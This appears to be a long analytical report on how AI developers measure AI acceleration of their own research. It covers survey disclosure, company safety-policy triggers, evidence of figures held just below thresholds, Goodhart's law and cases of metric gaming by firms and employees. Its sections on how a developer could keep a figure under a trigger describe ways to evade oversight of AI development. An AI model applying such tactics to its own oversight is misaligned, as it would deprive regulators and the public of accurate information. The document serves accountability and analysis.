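Some replies to Kwa's post dispute the assumption that researchers divide their time sensibly. Kwa reasons that they wouldn't produce so much code unless it was valuable. A sceptic could conclude from the same data that they are producing too much, perhaps because it is fun or because managers can easily see it. Much of the new code may also be for products, which could help the business without advancing research. One reply suggests having AI remove the useless lines from samples of human and AI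 code and comparing how much is left, which would at least help show how wordy AI code is.

If Kwa's figure of 2.8 times the output per researcher is right, then by Greenblatt's formula Anthropic's research as a whole would be going about 1.8 times as fast. Both figures could be true of a company that produces eight times as much code, but only the code figure is a direct count.

### What to disclose with a survey

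A useful disclosure would include:

1. The full questions and answer options, with the title and introduction that respondents saw.
2. The comparison: no AI or an earlier model, speed or value, and old tasks or new ones.
3. How many people the developer invited, how it chose them, how many answered, what jobs they do and how long they had used the model.
4. All the answers, without names, or at least the mean, the median and the range, with heavy users shown separately.
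5. The original answers as well as any that changed after a follow-up, and every missing or excluded answer.
6. Any check against measured work, such as a trial or a review of what the people with the highest estimates produced.
7. The formula and assumptions behind any step from personal uplift to the speed of the whole company.

A survey used to support a claim that AI falls short of some level also needs answer options that distinguish a remote chance from a substantial one. METR suggested adding "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting staff enter any percentage. A survey used to support a claim of high uplift needs to ask about value as well as speed, because the median answer on speed could be 3 even if the gain in useful research were much smaller.

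## Spotting figures held just below a trigger

Nobody can measure precisely how much AI speeds up research, and near a trigger even a small error can decide whether a developer takes on new duties. Under Anthropic's policy, 1.9 times the baseline pace and 2.1 times fall on opposite sides of the line, but it is barely possible to distinguish them with the available evidence. Economists studying many rules with similar sharp cut-offs have found firms and officials clustering on the more favorable side. Their main method needs far more data than AI developers can supply, but their studies suggest other signs to look for.

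### The triggers that matter now

Companies' own safety policies refer to the speed or automation of research. The versions below are Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. The laws are instead based on the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, and those in California, New York and Illinois also take revenue into account.

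| Rule | Trigger | Who judges it | What crossing it brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, pace | Two years of baseline progress in one year, with AI plausibly behind a substantial part of the increase | Anthropic | Monitoring of all critical development work, stronger security, deeper alignment tests |
| Anthropic, replacement | A model that could stand in for all its researchers and engineers at competitive cost | Anthropic | The same |
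| OpenAI, High | An effect like giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | OpenAI | Stronger security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | OpenAI | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Google DeepMind | Tighter security and a safety review |
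| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million of yearly revenue | The developer counts, under a legal definition | A published safety framework, regular risk summaries for the state, fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same two numbers | The developer counts, under a legal definition | Similar duties, with incident reports due within 72 hours |
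| EU, AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | The developer estimates, and the European Commission can also designate a model | Notice to the Commission within two weeks, testing, risk assessment, incident reports |

The laws leave some room for judgement, though less than the policies do. The Commission's guidelines accept a developer's estimate of computing if it is accurate to within about 30%, so a model with an estimate of 9 × 10²⁴ operations could have used almost 1.2 × 10²⁵. This matters mostly for smaller developers, because the leading ones are far above the computing and revenue thresholds and gain nothing by understating their figures slightly.

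The triggers that matter for the leading developers are the ones they judge themselves. Google DeepMind's trigger has no number, so an outsider can't tell whether a given figure is just below it. OpenAI's Critical level has a number, and crossing it has the most serious consequence, which is stopping work. We therefore expect the temptation to understate figures to be strongest there, although nobody has shown that OpenAI has done so.

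Crossing Anthropic's trigger would place lighter demands on the company. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic plans to respond by recording critical development activity and using AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. It would also invest in ambitious security research, test its models' alignment more systematically, and try to find more ways around its own safeguards than outside bug hunters do. The policy has more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

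The consequences of crossing a trigger could become more serious. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If lawmakers tied such a limit to measured acceleration, a figure just over the line could delay a developer by months, and developers would have much more reason to dispute small differences in the figure.

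### The wording of Anthropic's trigger

Anthropic's trigger concerns its pace of progress, and Anthropic warns in its policy that doubling this pace "is not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity. According to Zinner, Anthropic compares the current pace with two baselines: the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest extended progress it has seen without that help. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic can meet the trigger by either observing or expecting a doubling.

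The choice of baseline can easily decide whether a figure reaches a trigger. Suppose a developer's index of model capability rises by 29 points in a year. The developer thinks the index would have risen by 14 points without AI, and in its fastest earlier period it rose by 18 points a year. The 29-point rise is 2.1 times the first baseline but only 1.6 times the second.

The definition has also changed. The March 2025 version of the policy used effective computing, a measure that combines raw computing with better algorithms. Anthropic estimated that the effective computing behind the world's most capable model had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Two years of such progress in one would have meant roughly thousandfold growth (35 × 35). The table of contents of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an "Updated threshold for automation of AI R&D" among the changes since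 the previous report.

There are good reasons to drop the old test, since a developer can't observe the effective compute of a rival's model and would find a thousandfold increase hard to verify even in its own. But the company changed the test while its estimates were approaching the threshold, so readers should want to see the same evidence scored under both versions.

### How bunching reveals avoidance

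Suppose a law applies to firms with 50 or more employees and costs each of them €100,000 a year. A firm with 49 employees that could earn another €20,000 by hiring one more person has good reason not to. If many firms do this, there will be more firms than expected with 48 or 49 employees and fewer than expected with 50 or 51. Economists call the cluster on the cheaper side of a cut-off "bunching" and the shortage on the other side "missing mass".

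To measure either, researchers need to know what the distribution would have looked like without the rule. They usually leave out the sizes close to the cut-off, fit a smooth curve to the rest, and extend it across the range they left out. Kleven and Waseem (2013) developed a widely used version of this method with tax records from Pakistan, where crossing some income lines raised the tax rate on a person's entire income. Here is an invented example for the 50-employee law.

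| Employees | Firms the curve predicts | Firms in the data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 40 | 50 | +10 |
| 49 | 38 | 60 | +22 |
| 50 | 36 | 10 | −26 |
| 51 | 34 | 28 | −6 |

There are 32 more firms than expected below the line and 32 fewer above it, which suggests about 32 firms changed either their size or what they reported. The data can't show which they changed, or that the law was responsible if something else also changes at that size or if people like to report round numbers. A trigger of 2 has the rounding problem, because people round to 2 for innocent reasons.

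### Separating real avoidance from false reporting

French employment law provides the best-known example. At 50 employees, firms had to set up a works council, share profits with staff and follow more elaborate redundancy procedures. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007 and fitted an economic model to the break in firm sizes at 50. They estimated that the rules cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP if wages adjusted only partly, or 1.3% if they adjusted fully.

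These estimates mostly treat the missing firms as firms that really stayed small. However, Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2010), using data from the French statistics office, found a much smaller drop at 50 employees in payroll records than in tax returns. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) concluded that many firms declaring 49 employees were under-reporting. A firm writes its headcount on a tax return as a single number, whereas payroll records list each worker, and a worker missing from them may lose pension rights. Comparing an easily altered number with one that is hard to falsify is probably the most useful technique here for judging an automation figure.

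Many disclosure rules for American companies depend on public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu found that companies bunched just below several float thresholds that regulators introduced between 1992 and 2012. They estimated from the extent of this avoidance that disclosure and governance rules cost the median public company about 4% of its market value.

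A company can't invent its float, because markets set the share price, but it can influence the figure. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) studied companies with a reason to keep their float under $75 million, the level at which an outside auditor had to check their financial controls. These companies made real changes, investing less, paying more cash to shareholders and leaving fewer shares in outsiders' hands. They also announced more bad news and reported lower earnings, which may have been partly a matter of presentation.

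Chinese air-quality reports are stronger evidence of false figures. Officials wanted their cities to have many "blue sky" days, when the pollution index was 100 or less. In *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2014) examined the daily figures that cities reported between 2001 and 2010. About half of the cities reported particulate levels with a suspicious gap at the cut-off. A city can clean its air by closing factories, but it would struggle to hit 99 instead of 101 on a particular day. The suspicious reports also tended to come on days when a false figure would have been hardest to detect. Ghanem and Zhang call their evidence suggestive because they did not have the true readings.

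Andrews (2008) found that Beijing had also changed which monitoring stations it counted, bringing in cleaner locations, and that this explained some of the improvement. The average could have improved this way even if every reading was accurate and the air stayed the same. A developer could similarly lower a company-wide automation figure by dropping its most automated teams from it.

### Why a handful of developers can't produce this evidence

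Daily reports from 113 cities over ten years add up to more than 400,000 figures. A few AI developers together publish perhaps a dozen relevant figures a year, with different definitions and triggers, and these are too few and too inconsistent to fit a smooth curve to.

Near-misses will also happen by chance. If each of five honest developers has a 15% chance of landing between 1.8 and 2, the chance that at least one does is more than half. A rising estimate also has to pass through this range, and one that climbs by 0.1 every two months spends four months there before reaching 2.

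Computing thresholds may eventually suit bunching tests better, because many more companies train models and outsiders can estimate how much computing the models needed. A cluster of models just under 10²⁵ operations would be worth investigating. Some developers might have actually trained smaller models to avoid the EU's rules, while others might have left out training stages they should have counted.

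### What to watch instead

A single estimate of 1.9 means little, but a series of 1.8, 1.9, 1.9 and 1.9 over two years would be odd if the developer's agents, code and benchmark scores were improving at an increasing rate throughout. The explanation could be innocent, such as a computing bottleneck, but the developer should be able to identify it. The developer should also be able to give the probability that the true figure is above the trigger, not only a best guess.

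Changes to definitions and baselines are easier to check, provided the developer recalculates its earlier figure on the new basis. A developer whose figure falls from 2.1 to 1.7 because of a new baseline may have an excellent reason for the change, but it has still avoided the trigger by redefining the figure. A change that makes the trigger easier to cross deserves much less suspicion.

A company can keep a published figure low through delay, without making a false statement, because the figure may be right for the date it covers but out of date when readers see it. Anthropic's August report assessed its models as of 15 July. The Indian Express lists two unreleased models that Anthropic finished training after that date, one in August or September and the other in September or October. A fixed coverage date is reasonable, and arguably harder to manipulate than a flexible one. It becomes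 a problem when duties depend on the published figure and the company can wait months before updating it.

The evidence also arrives late. Anthropic told investors that much of it comes from "lagging indicators", since a benchmark trend shows faster progress only after the research has happened. Even an honest developer that acts only on observed results will usually cross its trigger some time before it says so.

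A company can also keep a figure below a trigger by choosing what the figure covers. It could transfer its most automated research to an affiliate, or assess each model separately when the trigger concerns the whole company's pace. In the second case, it could accurately report that a model has not crossed the threshold even if the company as a whole has.

### Anthropic's estimates against a trigger of two

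Anthropic's published estimates came close to its trigger within a few months.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Acceleration or finding |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public Risk Report | Less than 2 |
| September | Anthropic's technical document for Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| Autumn | Anthropic's technical document for Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
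| 9 November | Anthropic's technical document for Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the trigger, but the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic's second amendment to its S-1 | The company has met the trigger |

The 1.5 comes from thezvi, who wrote "at least a 1.5x speedup". A minimum of 1.5 and a central estimate of 1.7 can be consistent with the same pace, so they don't establish that progress sped up in between.

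We can use METR's interval to estimate roughly the chance that the true figure exceeded 2. If we assume errors are lognormal, the estimate is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by the same factor. On a natural logarithmic scale, the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is 0.624 wide. A 95% interval spans about 3.92 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 0.159. The distance from the estimate of 1.9 to 2 is 0.051, or about a third of a standard deviation, which gives a 37% chance that the true figure is above 2.

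This calculation is sensitive to small choices. METR's interval isn't symmetrical around 1.9, even on a logarithmic scale, and its midpoint is about 2.05. Centring the same curve on 2.05 instead raises the chance to 56%.

The figure also depends on how much of the acceleration is attributed to AI. METR guessed that about 80% was due to AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The extra speed is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would account for a pace of about 1.7.

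| Reading of the evidence | Figure | Rough chance of exceeding 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark trend, centred on METR's estimate | 1.9 | 37% |
| Benchmark trend, centred on the middle of the interval | 2.05 | 56% |
| Only the part due to AI, at 80% | 1.7 | 14% |
| METR's overall judgement from all its evidence | Around 2 | About 50% |

The 1.7 is useful, but it doesn't show whether the threshold in Anthropic's policy has been met. That depends on whether the total pace has doubled and whether AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. A total of 2.1 with 80% due to AI should therefore cross the line, even though the part due to AI is only about 1.9. A developer that wanted to stay below the line could quietly report the 1.9 instead of the 2.1.

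Other choices move the estimate further. Brinsa notes that METR's interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and that different assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR thought most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

Critics have also asked whether the trend includes a one-off jump. Anthropic used a much bigger training run for Mythos, and according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that progress looks only about 1.4 times as fast after allowing for this. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with both a jump and a faster trend afterwards, and got 1.63 times. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic let it publish. That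 is a fair reply, but it means outsiders can't check which estimate is best.

An earlier measurement shows how unstable such trends can be. In April, the trend line from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, released two months later, was 4.28 times as steep as the line before it. Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, was then close to the old line. A developer that treated every short-lived spike as a crossing would trigger its safeguards by accident, but one that always waited for more data could delay them for a long time.

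An honest developer could therefore have reported that it was below the trigger, at it, or probably above it. This shows that Anthropic had discretion, but not that it manipulated its figures.

People who knew the evidence well also reached different conclusions. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in November that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold, based on her colleagues' report and the company's policy. METR thought a crossing by 15 July plausible, but Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not happened by then. These views are compatible, because Anthropic's pace had probably increased between July and November.

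On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Because this judgment did not rely on what Anthropic had observed from current models, the Mythos 5.2 document could reach a different answer a day earlier. The new filing also dropped a sentence that said Anthropic had not designated any current model as over the threshold. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* describes the change as a reassessment of future risks and not necessarily the result of a recent breakthrough.

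Anthropic declared the crossing nine days before its shares began trading, which is the strongest evidence against the idea that it was holding its figure down. To stay below the line, it could have cited METR's 1.9, or its own reading of Mythos 5.2, and waited. A sceptic could answer that METR's report had made denial awkward and that securities law made silence risky. The filing also gave no figure for the expected acceleration, no date and no names of future models, so readers can't test the forecast behind it.

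The consequences of the declaration aren't clear yet. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". After the share sale, it announced that it would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Amodei said the aim was to "hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", which doesn't establish that the trigger caused the delay.

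On 5 November, Sam McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its policy. A week later, Zinner found no separate announcement of the crossing in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The analysis would be most useful if it gave monthly estimates for the whole of 2026, scored under both the old and new definitions, and the forecasts that led Anthropic to conclude it had crossed. Readers could then see when the company first had good reason to think it had crossed, and how long it took to say so.

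## What happens when the figure becomes a target

A figure that describes a company's research fairly well can stop doing so once managers set a target for it or lawmakers cap it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that any statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

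### Four ways the link can break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind this. To apply them, suppose a company wants faster research and measures it by the share of tasks that AI leads.

The regressional variant comes from noise. Any measurement is partly luck, so picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest ones. If half the variation between a company's teams is measurement error, a team that scores 20 points above average is only about 10 points above it. A company that shows off its top team to recruits will therefore exaggerate that team's performance without meaning to. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no imperfect measure can avoid this.

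In the extremal variant, the old relationship may no longer hold at unusually high or low values. Agents may take over the tasks that slowed researchers down as the share climbs from 20% to 50%, but only chores as it climbs from 90% to 97%, while people struggle to check all the output. Data from the lower range would not reveal this change.

Causal Goodhart happens when someone directly raises a measure that used to rise with the goal but didn't cause it. Good tools produce both a high AI share and fast research, so the two rise together. A manager who notices this may sincerely expect research to speed up if everyone is ordered to put every change through an agent, but the order will raise the share without improving the tools.

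Only the adversarial variant requires people whose goals differ from those of whoever chose the measure. In the standard story, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. Employees who want a better score can likewise invent tasks for agents to do, and a developer can do much the same when it reports to a regulator. The other variants can produce a gap between a figure and reality without anyone working against the measure's purpose, so such a gap isn't proof of gaming.

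Pushing too hard on a measure can be useless or harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that harm is more likely when the measure often misses the goal by an extreme amount. This suggests more caution about token counts, which have no upper limit, than about code shares, which can't be wrong by more than 100 percentage points.

### Why rewarding one task can starve another

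Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may stop teaching anything the test leaves out. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models this problem. A worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure only one. Pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus for the measured result. The worker will put in a reasonable amount of effort for the fixed sum alone, and doesn't mind how that effort is divided.

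Suppose a researcher splits a 40-hour week between handing work to agents and checking what they produce, and the company logs only the time spent handing work over. The value of the week is the square root of the product of the hours spent on each task.

| Pay | Hours delegating | Hours checking | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage, even split | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Fixed wage, uneven split | 30 | 10 | 17.3 |
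| Small bonus for delegating | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Large bonus for delegating | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Even a tiny bonus for delegating tasks moves all of the researcher's hours from checking to delegation, because the researcher had no preference between the two. A larger bonus makes the researcher work more hours but still do no checking. In this case the best bonus is zero, even if the company can count delegated tasks perfectly.

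Most researchers care whether their results are right, so a real bonus would have a milder effect. The bonus could even help if delegating more made checking easier, for example by teaching researchers where agents tend to fail. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, so that a bonus for one doesn't draw effort away from the other.

If a regulator can see a developer's automation share but not how well the developer's staff understand what the agents are doing, the developer will put more effort into the automation share.

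### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling productivity with AI within twelve months. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

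Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that rise would have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output 1.46-fold. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

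They also looked for signs of gaming. Output barely moved after the email, when a rush to please the boss should have shown up, and rose as each developer took up AI and kept using it. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, whereas it would have shrunk if engineers had been splitting up their work. Features and bug fixes grew faster than the total, so the engineers weren't padding it with routine maintenance. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

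He and colleagues treat these checks as evidence against gaming, but not as evidence that the added code was worth having. The size check seems the weakest, because wordier AI code can lengthen a pull request without adding any work.

Code review, which the target didn't cover, got worse. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person other than the author fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. Approvals without comment stayed at about half of all pull requests, so the typical reviewer was giving roughly twice as many of them. Automated reviewers covered 84% of pull requests by the end. Engineers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, but problems that build slowly could take longer to appear.

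The multitask model predicts this pattern, but a company with no target could also have run short of reviewers. The study therefore shows that the count may have missed something the company lost, but it doesn't show that anyone gamed the count.

The company could have made very different claims depending on which metric it chose. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its monthly spending on Claude Code tokens rose from $42 to $856 per developer, about 20-fold, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold.

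### How large the gap gets without gaming

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and unattended agents produced about 17 times as many lines of code and made 180% more commits, but published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that users can install.

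Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, so more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. If the two are weighted equally and human work stays fixed, doubling AI's output raises the combined output by about 21%, and unlimited AI output would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are invented, but any weights would produce a limit.

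In four app marketplaces, new apps became more common, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

This study doesn't cover internal targets, and the bottleneck explanation doesn't depend on gaming. Showing gaming would require more evidence, such as an admission, or activity that nobody could have wanted for its own sake.

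### Employees who ran up their token counts

Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and tracked token use on internal leaderboards, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, which draws on Financial Times reporting. One employee said some colleagues were using MeshClaw, an internal tool for building agents, just "to maximise their token usage".

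Amazon employees built a leaderboard called KiroRank, which scored people on their activity on the company's coding platform. Several told 404 Media that they had cheated to climb the rankings, including one employee whose managers had complained of too little AI use. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, reportedly told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI" (The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*). Amazon closed KiroRank in May 2026.

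Amazon said it shut down the leaderboard because it had achieved its goal of encouraging staff to use AI. A spokesperson described it as an informal tracker that "was never intended to promote the use of AI for usage's sake", according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon shuts down employee-built KiroRank leaderboard* (2026). That may well be true, but a leaderboard becomes a target once employees believe their managers are watching it, whatever its intended purpose.

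This fully counts as gaming, though the people who admitted it are anonymous and nobody has published how common it was. They were also inflating an internal usage count, which is quite different from a company's published automation figure.

The evidence about Meta is less clear. Fortune (2026) reported that an employee there built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", which covered more than 85,000 colleagues and gave the top 250 token users titles such as "Token Legend". The contest gave people a reason to waste tokens, but it doesn't show that they did. Even extreme use isn't necessarily wasteful. Computing's *Tokenmaxxing* mentions a user who reportedly prompted Claude about 460,000 times in nine working days, or roughly 35 times a minute around the clock. Only agents could send prompts that fast, but they might have been doing useful work.

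Among the published figures, OpenAI's 5.7 agent workdays per human workday looks the most exposed to gaming, because it counts running time. If OpenAI ranked its researchers by agent hours, a researcher could raise their rank by leaving agents running overnight on pointless work. There is no evidence that this has happened.

### Choosing which results to publish

AI developers have already had the chance to game a public ranking by choosing which results to disclose. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4.

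Picking the highest of several noisy scores exaggerates quality even if every score is measured honestly. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top scorer among 27 identical models will look about 20 points better than it is. Singh and colleagues tested the idea by secretly submitting the same model twice. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

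The simulations in "The Leaderboard Illusion" are less dependable than its other evidence, since one passage puts the gain at about 100 points from 10 versions and another at about 50 points from 20. The paper discloses that several of its authors worked at Cohere, a competitor on the leaderboard. They couldn't see the scores of other companies' private models, so they could show that companies were able to choose which scores to publish, but had to estimate how much anyone gained by doing so.

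The site's organisers rejected the study's conclusions. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says the site will state explicitly that every company may test several versions, and argues that the selection bias "vanishes rapidly" because new votes keep arriving after release. According to The Decoder, the organisers also wrote on X that it is good if testing helps companies build models that people prefer.

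Fresh votes are a good answer to the problem of luck, because a model that got 20 lucky points should lose them as people keep voting. But new votes won't remove the advantage of choosing from 27 models, or of tuning a model to the tastes of this site's voters. Whether that tuning distorts the score depends on whether the score is supposed to measure popularity or general ability.

Automation figures have no equivalent of the new votes that can correct a leaderboard score, because a developer usually publishes one number and nobody outside can measure it again. A developer could calculate its code share under eight definitions and publish the highest. It could also make ten noisy estimates of its acceleration and report the lowest to a regulator, which would understate the true value by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. Each number would come from a real calculation, so a reader could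 detect the selection only by seeing the results the developer left out.

### A high target and a low ceiling

No law yet caps the share of research that AI may lead, so the claims about ceilings below are predictions. Suppose AI leads 30 of a developer's 100 research tasks. Managers might demand 40%, or a law might allow no more than 25%.

| Pressure | Response | Calculation | Reported share | Work that AI really leads |
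|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target of 40% | Agents take over 10 tasks from people | 40 / 100 | 40% | More |
| Target of 40% | Staff invent 17 trivial tasks for agents | 47 / 117 | 40% | The same useful work |
| Ceiling of 25% | People approve 6 of AI's tasks unread, and raters count those as joint work | 24 / 100 | 24% | The same |
| Ceiling of 25% | The developer relabels 7 of AI's tasks as "support" and leaves them out | 23 / 93 | 24.7% | The same |
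| Ceiling of 25% | The developer splits 25 human tasks in two | 30 / 125 | 24% | The same |
| Ceiling of 25% | People take back 6 tasks | 24 / 100 | 24% | Less |

Invented tasks should be the easiest to catch, because they cost money and leave logs. Relabelling or splitting tasks leaves no trace in the work itself, but a reader could spot it by comparing this year's task list with last year's.

Token sign-offs are harder to detect, because genuine ones can look the same. At the company with the doubling target, about half of all pull requests had a human approval with no comment. Some of those reviewers presumably read the code carefully and had nothing to add. If a law treated any human approval as proof of human control, the company could truthfully report 68% coverage, even though people had written comments on only 21% of pull requests.

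Human review also tends to decrease as automation increases, even without a ceiling. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. A second person reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those that did. That gap disappeared when the data were weighted by contributor. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% before such agents were in use to below 30%. Requiring sign-off would raise that rate quickly but wouldn't give reviewers more time. If they had 100 hours to review 6,000 changes, they could spend an average of one minute on each.

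The two pressures can also affect the same company. Employees trying to meet an internal target may inflate the reported automation share until it exceeds a legal ceiling, even though the research is no more automated than before. The developer would then have good reason to tell the regulator that its own figure was too high, a claim the regulator could reasonably doubt.

### When a delay is what the rule intended

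A developer that returns tasks from AI to people lowers its automation figure, and the lower figure is accurate. Whether this counts as compliance or avoidance depends on the purpose of the ceiling on the figure.

If lawmakers chose 25% because people can't yet supervise more automation than that, a developer that stays at 24% has done what they wanted, even if it resents the rule and would automate more without it. If 25% only determines which developers must file detailed reports, lawmakers wanted information, and a developer that holds back to avoid filing denies them that information without saying anything false. French firms that really stayed at 49 employees to avoid having to set up works councils did something similar, since the requirement wasn't meant to keep firms small.

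Some delays in automation comply with a supervision rule on paper but defeat its purpose. A developer might restrain its agents only during measurement. If AI leads 24% of the work in the one week sampled each month and 35% in the other three, the true average is about 32%. Or the developer might take AI off six trivial tasks but keep it in charge of the most important ones, such as deciding which training runs get computing power. Both are gaming, because the figure falls while most of the activity the rule was meant to limit continues.

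A badly defined ceiling can also lead a developer to cut automation that it should keep. If automated monitoring of agents counts as AI-led work, the easiest way to get under a 25% ceiling may be to switch off some of that monitoring. The developer would then report honestly and comply fully, but its research would be less safe than before.

For a longer delay, it helps to ask what the developer did with the time. A developer that trained more reviewers and tested its safeguards used the delay as lawmakers presumably hoped. Another might spend the same months preparing thousands of experiments for its agents to run on the day the ceiling rises. Both would report 24% throughout, but the second would lose much less research speed, and its staff would be no better prepared to supervise the agents when the experiments began.

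## Testing a claim against compute, staffing and progress data

A developer has a lot of control over its automation figure but less over the other evidence that heavy automation would leave. If AI does most of the research, the developer must be running a great many agents and paying for their compute. Its hiring should change, and its models should eventually improve faster. An outsider can work out what a claim implies for compute, hiring and progress, then check whether the data fit.

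### What the claim implies, and where it should show up

The first step is to use the figure to predict how much faster AI progress should be, and the predicted speedup is often much smaller than the figure. *My picture of the present in AI* starts from a 1.6-fold speedup in engineering and concludes that overall AI progress is only about 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast. The effect is smaller because research also needs compute for experiments, and better algorithms account for only perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. The rest comes from bigger training runs and more data.

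Suppose the 1.6-fold gain in engineering makes research labour as a whole 1.4 times as productive. Using Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, algorithms then improve about 1.2 times as fast. If algorithms account for 70% of progress, the total pace rises by a factor of 0.7 × 1.2 + 0.3, or 1.14. Someone who expected the benchmarks to improve 1.6 times as fast would wrongly accuse this developer of exaggerating.

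Counts of agents need even more work before we can test them. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time in August, and its headcount was about 5,300. If the agents worked around the clock, they did the equivalent of 90,000 eight-hour shifts a day, or about 17 per employee. But Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for people. If the 30,000 includes waiting sessions, the figure falls to about 3.4 shifts per employee. We still don't know how much useful work an agent does in a day.

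Once we have a prediction, we can look for it in several records.

| Record | What we would expect if AI does much more of the research | An innocent reason for not seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used to run agents internally | A rise at least in line with the extra work | Newer models need less computing for the same task |
| Computing used for experiments | A rise, or more learned from each experiment | A shortage of chips |
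| Headcount and hiring | Slower hiring for the work agents do | New products, or a need for people to supervise agents |
| Pay | Smaller rises for routine engineering than for choosing research directions | Rivals bidding for the same staff |
| Release pace | Shorter gaps between models, or bigger gains from each | A pause for safety work |
| Benchmark trend | A steeper rise | Tests that models have nearly maxed out |

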